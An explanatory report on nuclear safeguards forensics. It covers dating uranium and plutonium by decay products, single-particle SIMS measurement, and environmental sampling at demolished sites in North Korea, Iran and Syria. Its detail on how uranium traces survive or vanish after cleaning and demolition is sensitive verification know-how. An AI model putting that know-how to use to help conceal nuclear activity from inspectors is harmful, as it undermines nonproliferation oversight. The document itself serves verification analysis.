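In plutonium, the usual parent is plutonium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years, and the product is americium-241, with one of about 433 years. The decay constants are 0.0485 and 0.0016 per year. If a sample has one americium atom for every ten atoms of plutonium-241, its age is

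t = 1/0.0469 × ln(1 + 0.10 × 0.0469/0.0485) = 1.97 years

Uranium laboratories mostly use uranium-234 and its product, thorium-230. Varga, Venchiarutti and colleagues (2015), in *IRMM-1000a and IRMM-1000b uranium reference materials certified for the production date*, give half-lives of 245,250 and 75,690 years. They measured 34 thorium atoms per million uranium-234 atoms in a batch of low-enriched uranium. Dividing that ratio by λ1, which is 2.83 millionths per year, gives 12.0 years. The uranium clock runs far more slowly than the plutonium one:

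| Years since purification | Americium-241 per atom of plutonium-241 | Thorium-230 per million atoms of uranium-234 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 57 |

A laboratory with about a gram of highly enriched uranium can date it without dissolving it. Nguyen and Zsigrai (2008), in *Basic characterization of highly enriched uranium by gamma spectrometry*, counted gamma rays from bismuth-214, which forms several decays after uranium-234. Thorium-230 and then radium-226 have to build up first, so the bismuth signal grows with the square of the age. The method gave 42 ± 3 years for a powder that had reached Hungary before 1960, which matched the age expected in 2001, and 23 ± 3 years for a test sample from an exercise on seized material.

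### When purification was incomplete

The formula assumes that purification removed all of the decay product and that no parent or product has escaped or entered since. Any leftover product adds to R, so the material looks older than it is. For enriched uranium, the error is roughly the fraction of thorium left behind multiplied by the uranium's previous age.

Groopman, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *Uranium particle age dating, aggregation, and model age best estimators*, measured the error caused by thorium left in uranium after purification. Chemists at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory took uranium last purified 32 years earlier, purified it again in September 2021 and made it into new particles. The measured ages were 0.21 years too high, which means the chemists had removed 99.3% of the thorium. Varga and colleagues wanted an error of less than six hours in a reference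 material, so they planned four rounds of separation. A trial round reduced the thorium by a factor of about 96, and four such rounds would reduce it by a factor of about 85 million.

Natural uranium concentrate is much harder to date. In old ore, thorium-230 has built up until it decays as fast as it forms, at about 0.31 atoms per atom of uranium-234. A mill that removed 99.9% of this thorium would still leave as much as 110 years of uranium-234 decay would produce, so new concentrate would appear that old. Later conversion to uranium hexafluoride removes more of the thorium, which forms a solid fluoride and stays behind when the uranium becomes a gas.

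Measuring a second decay product can reveal errors caused by incomplete purification. Uranium-235 decays through a short-lived isotope to protactinium-231, which chemists rarely remove with exactly the same efficiency as thorium. If the ages calculated from thorium and protactinium agree, the purification was probably thorough. If they differ, the younger one is closer to the true age, provided that nothing has escaped from the sample.

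### Single uranium particles

A particle contains so few thorium atoms that counting them becomes the main problem. The table shows what a particle of 90% enriched uranium one micrometre across would contain 20 years after purification, if 1% of the uranium is uranium-234. The calculation is for an instrument that registers 4% of the atoms, about the yield that Groopman and colleagues used in their simulations.

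| Uranium | Uranium-234 atoms | Thorium-230 atoms | Thorium atoms registered | Measured age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% enriched | 130 million | 7,200 | 290 | 20 ± 1 years |
| 3.6% enriched | 3.7 million | 210 | 8 | 20 ± 7 years |
| Natural | 680,000 | 38 | 1 or 2 | No useful figure |

If the instrument detected two thorium atoms from the natural particle, the true age could be between about 3 and 90 years at 95% confidence. A 90% enriched particle would yield about 14 thorium counts after one year, enough to date it to within about four months. The errors also grow with age, so two batches made a year apart are easier to distinguish when fresh than 20 years later.

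The detector also registers counts when no ions arrive. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the large-geometry SIMS instrument gives about 0.6 false counts during the 400 seconds it spends on thorium. The manufacturer's specification allows up to 20, which would obscure the signal from the one-year-old particle. Scattered uranium-235 ions add about half a count. Thorium and uranium also turn into ions at different rates, so analysts calibrate the instrument with particles of a 90% enriched material purified in January 1958. That calibration varies by about 3.5% from one particle to the next, or 0.7 years on an age of 20. The relative rates change as the beam wears a particle away, so analysts must consume more than half of it to get a reproducible age.

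*Age Dating of Individual Micrometer-Sized Uranium Particles by Secondary Ion Mass Spectrometry* (Fauré and Dalger, 2017) reports the age and isotopic composition of single particles, determined together. Dating single particles matters for swipes because dissolving a mixture of old and new uranium gives an age that matches neither. *Advances in age-dating of individual uranium particles* (Szakal, Simons and colleagues at NIST, 2019) extends the method to younger, smaller and less enriched particles. It reports tests on reference materials and real-world samples 15 to 60 years old, with particles 0.6 to 6.8 micrometres across. *Dual Chronometer Measurements of Uranium Particles by LG-SIMS* (Williamson, Groopman and Simons, 2023) covers the use of two clocks on single particles.

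The remade particles allowed a stricter test because their true age was known. They were enriched to about 63%. Groopman and colleagues measured 91 of them in sessions over three and a half years, starting three months after production. Apart from the constant 0.21-year offset, the measured ages increased at the same rate as the true ages. False counts and scattered uranium made up about a fifth of the thorium signal in the first session and about 3% in the last.

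Analysts can also combine several particles, but they must add up the counts before calculating an age. Averaging the separate ages biases the result upwards when each particle gives only a few counts. In a simulation of 20 particles, averaging made the material look about 17% too old. Measuring a hundred natural uranium particles of the size in the table would take more than 13 hours and give about 150 thorium counts and 60 false ones, enough to date 20-year-old material to within about two years. All the particles would have to come from one batch, which is hard to establish for natural uranium because its isotopic ratio is the same almost everywhere.

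Particle dating is most useful for highly enriched uranium. Groopman and colleagues note that determining the age of uranium and plutonium is a top research priority for the IAEA, and that more laboratories are now preparing to date particles.

### North Korea, 1992

Plutonium is easier to date, and in 1992 americium helped to contradict North Korea's first declaration to the IAEA. The country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), its officials then declared that they had separated about 100 g of plutonium, too little for a bomb, in a single campaign in spring 1990. They said they had extracted it from a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon, in an unfinished plant they called the Radiochemical Laboratory. They also said their scientists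 had separated some grams in 1975 from the fuel of a research reactor.

Inspectors collected samples of the declared plutonium and of the liquid waste. They also swiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where operators handled freshly purified plutonium. The results contradicted the declaration in several ways:

| North Korea's declaration | What the samples indicated | North Korea's reply |
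|---|---|---|
| One campaign, in 1990 | Americium in the glove boxes pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991 | A denial, with few operating records to support it |
| Plutonium and waste from the same fuel | The share of plutonium-240 in the waste and glove boxes differed from that in the plutonium product | Waste from 1975 had mixed with the newer waste |
| Lightly irradiated fuel | The fuel had spent longer in use, or at higher power, than declared | The IAEA had not allowed properly for variations in irradiation |

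*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes the inconsistencies more generally, as a mismatch between the plutonium, the waste and the declared history of the fuel. The three dates come from Albright, an analyst at a Washington research institute.

The ratio of americium to plutonium-241 is about 5% one year after separation, 10% after two years and 16% after three, so a difference of one year is easy to measure. Americium left by poor purification might have made plutonium from 1990 look as if it came from 1989, but not from 1991. A trace of plutonium separated in 1975 would also only have made a sample look older, because by 1992 that material would have held about 1.3 americium atoms for each atom of plutonium-241.

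Operators could have produced a 1991 date without new fuel by purifying some of the 1990 plutonium again, which would have reset its measured age. But repurifying plutonium does not change its share of plutonium-240, which also differed. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought that North Korea's account could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the ones in the glove boxes.

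The dates may miss some campaigns, because a swipe can pick up dust from several. Equal amounts of plutonium-241 from 1989 and 1991 would give an average age of about two years and look like a campaign in 1990. More importantly, an age does not show how much plutonium the operators separated. The IAEA considered two possible sources for the extra plutonium. The research reactor could have supplied a few tens of grams at most, while the Yongbyon reactor could have supplied several kilograms. In January 1993 the agency told North Korea that it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms".

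The waste might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated, because it contains the fission products from all the dissolved fuel. American satellite photographs showed what looked like two hidden waste sites near the plant. Inspectors had visited one of them in September 1992 and seen only a one-storey building under military control, but later information indicated that it had a floor below ground. North Korea refused access to both sites, calling them military. The IAEA's Board called for access on 25 February 1993, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

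Measurements on a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the reactor could also have tested North Korea's claim that almost all of the first load had been there since 1986, because replacement fuel would have been less irradiated. But in May 1994 operators began to unload the reactor quickly and would not let the IAEA select rods, and by 2 June the agency considered the opportunity lost. Albright estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg of weapon-grade plutonium before the inspections, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. The estimate relied partly on intelligence, and he warned that such estimates might be high because nobody wanted to underestimate the amount.

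It is still uncertain whether North Korea removed a full load of fuel, or part of one, during a reactor shutdown of 70 to 100 days in 1989. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea’s Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, simulated what inspectors could learn from reprocessing waste if they gained access to it. Eight isotopic ratios were enough to distinguish a history with a full unloading in 1989 from one without it. The simulation assumed that all the waste was in one tank and did not consider a partial unloading. The method could estimate the burnup of each load of fuel, but hardly narrowed down when each had left the reactor. The estimates of total plutonium production were close, at 79 ± 2 kg without the early unloading and 83 ± 3 kg with it.

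### A record in plastic seals

All of these methods require a sample of the nuclear material itself. Connick and colleagues proposed examining the plant's seals instead. Pipe joints in a centrifuge plant can have gaskets made of PTFE, the plastic used in non-stick pans. Uranium in the passing gas emits alpha particles, which penetrate about 20 micrometres into the plastic and break its long molecules. Shorter molecules crystallise more easily, so a damaged sample gives off more heat when it solidifies after melting.

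To imitate this damage, the researchers fired helium ions, which are the same as alpha particles, from an accelerator into PTFE film. They modelled how much radiation a gasket would receive in a year at each enrichment and fitted a curve to the measurements:

| One year's exposure to uranium at | Heat released on solidifying (joules per gram) |
|---|---|
| No exposure | 18.9 |
| 5% enrichment | 20.5 |
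| 20% enrichment | 22.9 |
| 90% enrichment | 27.3 |

Highly enriched uranium does more damage mainly because it contains more uranium-234. The researchers concluded that the method could detect the production of less than one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium, but inspectors would need to know the plant's layout to convert a dose into an amount of uranium.

A single gasket records only the total dose, so a small amount of highly enriched uranium and a large amount of low-enriched uranium can give the same reading. Connick and colleagues calculate that a plant would have to make about 280 times as much 5% enriched uranium as 90% enriched uranium to produce the same dose. A second gasket from another point in the cascade could distinguish the two cases. Neither gasket would show when the exposure took place.

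The damage would be difficult to forge, because damage from a one-directional beam varies with depth differently from damage by a gas that emits particles in all directions. The researchers cut samples into slices about a micrometre thick and found that the damage faded out at about the expected depth. The undamaged plastic underneath can also serve as a control, which matters because even unirradiated pieces of the same film varied noticeably, and gaskets from an unknown manufacturer could differ more.

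The experiment did not include gaskets from a working plant or plastic that had been in contact with uranium hexafluoride. Even if the method works on real gaskets, an operator can replace them, and a new gasket holds no trace of the gas that passed through the pipe before.

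## Sampling a site that has been cleaned or demolished

An operator can remove the machines, scrape the floors or tear down the building before inspectors arrive. Iranian crews demolished, scraped or paved over parts of five sites that interested the IAEA: Lavisan-Shian, Parchin, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. Samples from four of them still contained processed uranium, though those from Parchin contained only two particles.

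### Why traces survive

Cleaning removes dust from surfaces that people can reach, but particles a micrometre across also settle in joints between floor slabs, in screw threads and behind flanges. Washing can carry them into drains, where they collect in sludge. Others leave the building on boots and tyres and end up in the soil. At one British nuclear site, contractors who were not trying to hide anything demolished everything above ground and still had to remove the concrete base slab and treat the soil beneath it.

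Equipment removed from a site carries dust with it. Iran told the IAEA that it had dismantled and decontaminated the glove boxes from its plutonium experiments and sent them to Esfahan for storage in 2000. Samples from one box still contained plutonium, and its isotopic composition did not match that of the plutonium solution Iran had presented. According to IAEA (2004), Iran explained that this box had been used to make smoke detectors in the early 1980s. If so, the traces had lasted about 20 years and came from that work rather than from the plutonium experiments.

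Demolition removes the surfaces themselves, which makes a clean result much harder to interpret. Take the plant from earlier in this account that lost 25 micrograms of uranium, or about five million particles. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the inspectors' cloths pick up one in every thousand particles still on the site and that the laboratories miss none. If the cloths should hold m particles on average, the chance that they hold none is e^(−m):

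| Condition of the site | Particles left | Average number on the cloths | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 5,000,000 | 5,000 | Practically zero |
| Cleaned, with one particle in 1,000 left | 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Cleaned, then demolished, with one in 100 of those left | 50 | 0.05 | 95% |

Suppose also that, before the visit, the IAEA puts the chance that the plant existed at 50%. A negative result from the cleaned building would cut that chance to below 1%, while one from the demolished site would cut it only to 49%.

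Processed natural uranium is even harder to detect after demolition, because inspectors may have only soil to sample, and soil already contains natural uranium. Laboratories would have to find individual particles whose chemical form shows that the uranium was processed.

### The five sites

The dates for four of the sites come from the IAEA's *与伊朗伊斯兰共和国缔结的《不扩散核武器条约》相关保障协定*, the Chinese edition of a comprehensive report that the agency sent to its Board at the end of May 2025. The report does not assess Parchin; the 2011 date for the start of the clean-up there comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2*.

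| Site | Clearing | Sampling | Uranium found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | December 2003 to March 2004 | 28–30 June 2004 | None in soil or plants |
| Parchin | From 2011, over several years | September 2015 | Two particles of processed natural uranium |
| Turquzabad | July 2018 to February 2019 | 22 February 2019 | Many processed natural particles, some low-enriched and some slightly depleted |
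| Varamin | January to May 2004 | 28 September 2020 | Processed natural particles |
| Marivan | July to December 2019; bunker, December 2020 to January 2021 | 27 August 2020 | Depleted particles |

### Lavisan-Shian

Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, housed the Physics Research Centre, a defence ministry body. An Iranian opposition group drew attention to the site in May 2003. By March 2004, according to Iran Watch, the buildings, rubble and topsoil had been removed. Iran said that the authorities had ordered the ministry to return the land to the city after a dispute, and that nobody had done any fuel-cycle work there.

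Inspectors collected soil and plants in June 2004. They also sampled two whole-body counters, which measure the radioactivity inside a person. One of the counters had stood at the site. The soil and plants showed no evidence of nuclear material, but the IAEA warned that the razing would have made such evidence very difficult to detect. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that the clearing was so thorough that no sampling was possible, and that Iran refused access to the rubble. The IAEA's account contradicts the first claim, though the samples were largely inconclusive.

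Equipment removed from the site was more informative. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the IAEA found uranium particles on vacuum equipment that Iran had once stored there. This was apparently the equipment that inspectors swiped at a technical university in 2006.

In 2019 the IAEA examined information, including photographs, about a disc of natural uranium metal drilled in 2003, and traced the drilling to Lavisan-Shian. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) puts the stock there at ten undeclared discs weighing about 10 kg in total. By 2025 the agency had concluded that Iran used the metal to make explosively driven neutron sources, which release neutrons to start the chain reaction as a weapon implodes. It dated two explosive tests with these sources to 15 February and 3 July 2003.

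The IAEA saw "no verification value" in returning to the levelled ground. Its inspectors instead looked for the disc in 2020 and 2021 at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, where Iran had made similar ones. They did not find it, but could not rule out that it had been melted down and recast. In March 2022 the agency said the question was no longer outstanding at that stage, but in 2025 it stressed that this did not mean Iran had resolved it.

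If the IAEA is right, its 2004 samples did not reveal that people had machined uranium metal at the site. The agency learned of the drilling from photographs and other information rather than from samples of the site. It compared analyses and pictures of the metal with data from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory and concluded that the metal had come from experiments there between 1995 and 2000.

### Parchin

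SIPRI's *Environmental sampling in Iran* (2016) describes Parchin as a large military-industrial factory. The IAEA was interested in one building there because of suspected nuclear weapons work. A memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2016) reports that satellite images showed Iran demolishing five other buildings nearby and paving or landscaping much of the ground.

The IAEA gained access only with the nuclear agreement of July 2015, and on unusual terms. Iranian staff wiped the surfaces while the IAEA observed remotely. According to the IAEA, this happened in the days before its head, Yukiya Amano, visited the building on 20 September. Tasnim News Agency's *IAEA Chief Confirms Integrity of Iran's Parchin Sampling Process* (2015) reported that Amano vouched for the samples and said the agency had used an established procedure to authenticate them. The arrangement casts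 more doubt on a clean result than on a positive one, because a collector could wipe too lightly without a remote observer noticing, but Iran could hardly claim that inspectors had brought in particles that its own staff collected.

Iran said that the building at Parchin had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The samples contained no explosives or explosive ingredients to support this, but they did contain two particles of chemically processed natural uranium. *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (Heinonen, 2016) points out that the finding appeared in a footnote to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). It also cites American officials who thought the particles probably came from past weapons work.

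Two particles are weak evidence, because dust can reach a military site from elsewhere. They would fit the claim by Albright and colleagues that Iran tested some of its neutron sources in an explosives chamber at Parchin, since those sources contained natural uranium. The IAEA could have looked for more particles if it had been free to return and wipe other surfaces.

### Turquzabad

Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, had an open-air warehouse full of shipping containers. Iran had already begun to empty the warehouse when public allegations of nuclear storage there appeared in September 2018. From early November, the IAEA saw crews scraping and landscaping the ground in satellite images. Inspectors took samples the following February.

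The laboratories found many particles of processed natural uranium whose composition suggested conversion. Further analysis found low-enriched particles that contained uranium-236, some enriched to 18% uranium-235, and slightly depleted particles. In 2020 the IAEA told Iran that the enriched and depleted particles resembled those from Iran's imported centrifuge parts, but by 2025 the agency still had no assessment of where the low-enriched ones had come from.

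Iran offered several explanations, and the IAEA tested them:

- Iran said that the warehouse was a scrapyard that might have received old equipment from declared plants, including the uranium plant at Bandar Abbas. The IAEA took samples at Bandar Abbas and found that uranium there commonly contained certain impurities, which the Turquzabad particles lacked.
- Iran said that somebody had planted the uranium. The IAEA asked for footage, because inspectors had noticed an unusual number of security cameras. Iran replied that it had installed them only after 27 September 2018, but photographs, some from Iranian media, showed them in place earlier.
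- Iran said that it had cut up all the containers for scrap, and played a video in April 2025 to show how quickly this could be done. Satellite images did not fully support the claim. The IAEA thinks that some containers left intact for an unknown place.

In May 2025 Iran added that a covert network of Iranians and foreigners had contaminated Turquzabad and Varamin. It supplied official documents, media reports and two printed emails, but the IAEA did not consider these enough to change its assessment.

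The strongest evidence against sabotage comes from the isotopes. Iran had made the metal at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory almost entirely from one foreign supplier's uranium tetrafluoride, which had distinctive shares of uranium-236 and uranium-234. In March 2022, at its conversion plant in Esfahan, Iran dissolved 302.7 kg of scrap and waste from that work, and inspectors took samples. Natural uranium particles from Turquzabad had the same isotopic signature.

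The laboratory's declared material had been under IAEA seal since 2003, so anyone who wanted to plant matching dust in 2018 would have needed another source of it. Such a source could have existed if the supplier had sold the same batch elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that the particles came from uranium Iran had never declared, or from contaminated equipment.

The IAEA also used uranium-236 to check the laboratory's accounts. The isotope's share was lower in the dissolving tanks than in the laboratory's material, which meant that other natural uranium had diluted it. If the share fell to 80% of its original value, for instance, a fifth of the uranium would have come from elsewhere. Iran said that the tanks had still held leftovers from earlier use. After subtracting the extra uranium, the IAEA found less uranium in the laboratory's waste than Iran had declared in 2003, and the difference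 was far larger than measurement error could explain. The agency concluded that Iran had had more undeclared metal than the 10 kg at Lavisan-Shian.

### Varamin

According to the IAEA, Varamin was a pilot plant that processed uranium ore into uranium oxide between 1999 and 2003 and may also have made small amounts of uranium hexafluoride. The Physics Research Centre had set it up in 1997. When Iran closed the plant, staff sorted the equipment into 13 shipping containers, marking five as essential and eight as non-essential. One essential container held small cylinders that were heavily contaminated with hexafluoride and may have been full of it.

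Crews then demolished most of the buildings and scraped the ground. Iran refused an IAEA request for access in January 2020 and agreed only after the agency's director general visited that August. Inspectors arrived more than 16 years after the demolition and still found particles of processed natural uranium.

Iran said that the site had made sodium sulphate until 2004. The IAEA replied that neither satellite images nor samples supported this claim, and that a sodium sulphate plant would not explain the uranium. Iran also blamed sabotage. The IAEA concluded that the containers from Varamin had ended up at Turquzabad and stayed there until 2018. Environmental samples from both places supported this conclusion, although the work at Varamin could not account for the enriched particles.

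### Marivan

Marivan, near the town of Abadeh, had an explosives test range and a separate support area. The IAEA assesses that Iran carried out several explosive tests there in 2003, four of them with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, and planned further tests with neutron detectors. The IAEA does not know whether the planned tests took place.

Demolition in the support area began in July 2019, immediately after the IAEA had told Iran what the Turquzabad samples contained. The agency asked Iran to stop on 17 July, but the work continued until December. Iran also refused access to this site in January 2020. Inspectors arrived that August and found depleted uranium particles in the support area, but they could not enter the control bunker on the test range, which Iran demolished a few months later.

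Iran said that a private buyer had demolished the support buildings to recover metal, that unknown people had looted the bunkers, and that the IAEA's photographs of them were fabrications. The photographs matched the satellite images and what inspectors had seen. Iran attributed the uranium first to sabotage and later to mining by another country in the 1960s and 1970s. That country had told the IAEA in 2021 that Iran's information showed no link between its own work and the particles. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* notes that the IAEA nevertheless called the mining explanation "possible" when it closed the question in 2023. In 2025 the IAEA noted that neutron sources can also use depleted uranium.

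### The conclusions of May 2025

The IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan were "part of an undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). Between 2009 and 2018, Turquzabad stored material or heavily contaminated equipment from that programme. The agency found that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stocks or kept it outside safeguards. The agency had no credible sign that such a programme was still running.

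On 12 June the Board adopted a non-compliance resolution. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* reports that the IAEA considered the clearing of sites and the inaccurate explanations consistent with concealment. Iran's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* (2025) responds that nobody has shown any diversion to military use, and that no credible evidence links the open questions to a proliferation risk.

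Clearing a site does not prove nuclear work, since owners demolish buildings for many reasons. It can still be informative when the explanation for the demolition doesn't fit what was done. A scrap dealer might want the steel at Turquzabad but would gain nothing from scraping the soil. The timing at Marivan is also hard to attribute to chance. The IAEA had further reason for concern about Iran's preparations because it had evidence that Iran had obtained and analysed confidential IAEA documents. Albright and colleagues say that these included questions inspectors intended to ask.

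Removing equipment from a site can also create a new place to sample. Iran kept the equipment from Varamin, and the containers carried uranium from that site to Turquzabad, where inspectors found it 15 years later. Without the move, the IAEA would have had less evidence that the two sites were connected.

### Access since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On 25 June Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the president approved the law a week later (IAEA, 2025). An agreement reached in Cairo on resuming inspections lasted until 20 November, when Iran declared it terminated. In February 2026 a new war stopped all the agency's field work in Iran. IAEA (2026) reported one inspection since then, at the Bushehr power reactor around the beginning of June, and said that Iran had not engaged with the agency on the questions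 in the May 2025 report.

Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* that inspectors had still not returned to Iran's bombed enrichment sites by 1 September. The IAEA estimated that before the attacks Iran had held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. In November, The National reported that the agency did not know the exact location of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025, or whether the plant held nuclear material.

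Swipes from the bombed plants could not show where the 440.9 kg has gone, because those buildings will be full of dust from declared enrichment. Even the 83.7% particles at Fordow are already in the IAEA's records. Samples from the new plant at Isfahan would be more useful. Particles enriched to near 60% there would suggest that part of the stock, or equipment contaminated by it, had passed through, but they would not show how much. Iran has also had more than a year to clear any place it chooses.

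### Counting the sites that came out clean

The Iranian cases could mean that cleaning usually fails because some dust always remains. They could also be a biased sample, since they would not include a site that a state cleaned perfectly or that nobody suspected. The same limitation applies to the example of Kalaye Electric, a renovated workshop where inspectors still found dust containing enriched uranium.

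The selection bias is smaller than it seems for the five sites, because the IAEA picked them using photographs, documents, satellite images and public allegations, before it had found any particles there. A site could therefore be on the list even if its samples showed no processed uranium, as Lavisan-Shian was. Sampling found processed uranium at the other four, but with so few cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%, at 95% confidence. If Parchin's two particles do not count, the range is 15% to 95%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the sites belonged to one country and the containers carried dust between two of them.

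Iran cleared both Lavisan-Shian and Varamin in early 2004. Inspectors reached Lavisan-Shian within about three months and found no uranium in the soil, but they found uranium at Varamin 16 years later. The delay evidently mattered less than the work done at each site and whether any buildings remained. Workers had processed ore at Varamin for years and some of its buildings survived, while at Lavisan-Shian they had drilled a small amount of metal and every building was gone.

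It therefore seems that cleaning a building where people have processed uranium for years often fails to remove the evidence, while removing the whole site can succeed, at least at the site itself. We cannot tell from the five cases how many sites have escaped notice altogether, because a state careful enough to remove every particle may also be careful with its photographs and documents.

Better evidence would come from a list of sites that does not depend on anyone having found traces. The IAEA holds the entire archive of Iran's weapons programme, in which Albright and colleagues count roughly 15 other major sites. If Iran let inspectors sample every site where the documents place nuclear material, the share of clean results would show how often clearing works. Inspectors would have to leave out sites that never handled nuclear material, because a clean result there would be correct.

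The IAEA could test the method without Iran's help by sampling old uranium plants after their operators openly demolish them. The laboratories would not know which sites had handled uranium. The trial at Lucas Heights in Australia found traces 14 years after the operators dismantled their centrifuges, but the building was still standing and nobody had tried to hide the work. A harsher test is possible when a new government opens its predecessor's files, because analysts can compare the sites it reveals with what inspectors found while the old government was still clearing them. Syria's new authorities gave the IAEA that opportunity in 2026.

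## Syria from the first samples to the uranium store, 2008 to 2026

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building near the Euphrates in Syria's eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. The IAEA calls the site Dair Alzour, but it is often called al-Kibar. In April 2008 American officials published photographs and said the building had been a nuclear reactor that Syria had nearly finished with North Korean help. Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018.

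The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) lists the allegations that the agency received in 2008. According to these allegations, a building in Syria had been a reactor that used graphite to slow its neutrons and gas to carry away its heat, and was not set up to make electricity. The reactor had allegedly never run or been loaded with nuclear material, and three other sites in Syria supposedly belonged to the same project. A reactor of this kind can run on natural uranium, so its owner can make plutonium without an enrichment plant. Syria said the building had been a military installation with no nuclear purpose, and denied any nuclear cooperation with North Korea.

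### Samples from a levelled site

Syrian crews cleared the site within seven weeks of the raid. They recovered much of the equipment, covering parts of the ruin while they worked, then demolished and buried the rest. Inspectors visited on 23 June 2008, more than nine months after the bombing. Syria then refused repeated requests for a second visit, arguing that its safeguards agreement did not oblige it to say more about a military site. The IAEA replied that the agreement contained no exception for military sites.

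The samples from that one visit contained a significant number of particles of processed natural uranium, along with graphite and stainless steel. Several laboratories in the IAEA's network analysed the samples further and found more uranium particles. Syria had declared no uranium of this type.

Only the uranium tied the site to nuclear work, and the graphite and steel added little evidence. Reactor graphite has to be extremely pure, because impurities such as boron absorb neutrons, but the graphite particles were too small for the laboratories to test their purity. The steel was of types suited to nuclear use but also to many other uses.

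If the site held a natural-uranium reactor that had never run, as alleged, the dust should have contained processed natural uranium at most. Such a reactor would contain no fission products or plutonium, and its fuel would leave no enriched particles.

Even the natural uranium needed explaining, because the reactor had allegedly not received any fuel. Workers or equipment could have carried dust from a fuel factory, or fuel could already have been stored at the site. In 2011 the IAEA still could not say where the particles had come from.

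### Did missiles bring the uranium?

Syria said the uranium came from the missiles that destroyed the building. The claim had some basis, because some armies use uranium in weapons designed to pierce armour or concrete. Such weapons normally contain depleted uranium, which is cheap and very dense.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (February 2009) assigns a "low probability" to the explanation that the uranium came from missiles, because the particles' isotopic and chemical composition and their shape were all inconsistent with uranium munitions.

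The isotopic test clearly distinguishes natural from depleted uranium. In the earlier example, a natural uranium particle 0.3 micrometres across gave about 25,000 counts of uranium-235. A depleted particle of the same size, with 0.3% uranium-235, would give only about 10,000. Soil clinging to the particle could not hide the difference, because a soil grain 10 micrometres across contains about 1.4 femtograms of natural uranium, compared with about 135 femtograms of uranium in the particle.

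A natural isotopic composition would not rule out a weapon made of natural uranium, though such a weapon would be unusual. The chemistry and shape of the particles therefore mattered too. Uranium that burns on impact melts and tends to leave rounded oxide droplets, whereas dust from a chemical plant or workshop can have many other forms. The IAEA did not publish its measurements or pictures of the particles, so outsiders could not check this part of the argument.

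By 2011 the agency was giving slightly different reasons, citing the shape and distribution of the particles. It found it improbable that they had come from the weapons or, as Syria had also suggested, through the air. It did not explain why the distribution counted against these explanations. Uranium from a missile would probably be most plentiful around the points of impact.

Syria could have tested its claim that the uranium came from the missiles. The IAEA asked to sample the debris, the weapon remains and the salvaged equipment, and to see any analysis Syria had made of the materials used in the bombing. If the missiles had contained uranium, their fragments should have carried far more of it than the surrounding soil. Syria provided neither access nor analysis. If it believed its explanation, it would have had good reason to provide both, although it might also have wanted to hide a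 military secret unrelated to nuclear work.

In December 2008 Israel told the IAEA only that it rejected the Syrian claim and "could not have been the source of the uranium particles". The agency asked for specific information about the munitions in May 2009, and two years later it had received nothing more. Since the agency did not know what the weapons were made of, it was right to stop at "low probability".

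According to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026), Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, rejected the IAEA's conclusion about the uranium's chemical composition in February 2009 and denied that the samples contained graphite.

### Particles in the Damascus research reactor

In August 2008 inspectors also took routine swipe samples at Syria's declared research reactor in Damascus. The Miniature Neutron Source Reactor, a Chinese model, produces 30 kilowatts of heat, about 1/800 as much as the reactor Syria allegedly built in the desert. The results reached the IAEA in May 2009. According to the IAEA's June 2009 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*, processed natural uranium particles were found inside the hot cells and on associated equipment, again of a type that Syria had not declared. Further samples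 in 2009 also contained such particles.

Syria changed its explanation as the evidence came in:

| Date | Syria's explanation | What the IAEA found |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | The particles came from laboratory reference materials or from a shielded transport container | Its samples supported neither source |
| November 2009 | Staff had made tens of grams of uranyl nitrate from Syrian yellowcake without reporting it | In March 2010 inspectors found another small quantity of undeclared uranyl nitrate |
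| March 2010 | The work had taken place in a different part of the reactor facility | Syria's statements still did not match the findings, and scientific papers described other conversion experiments |
| April 2011 | Syria let inspectors visit the yellowcake plant and made its researchers available | The results were "not inconsistent" with Syria's account |

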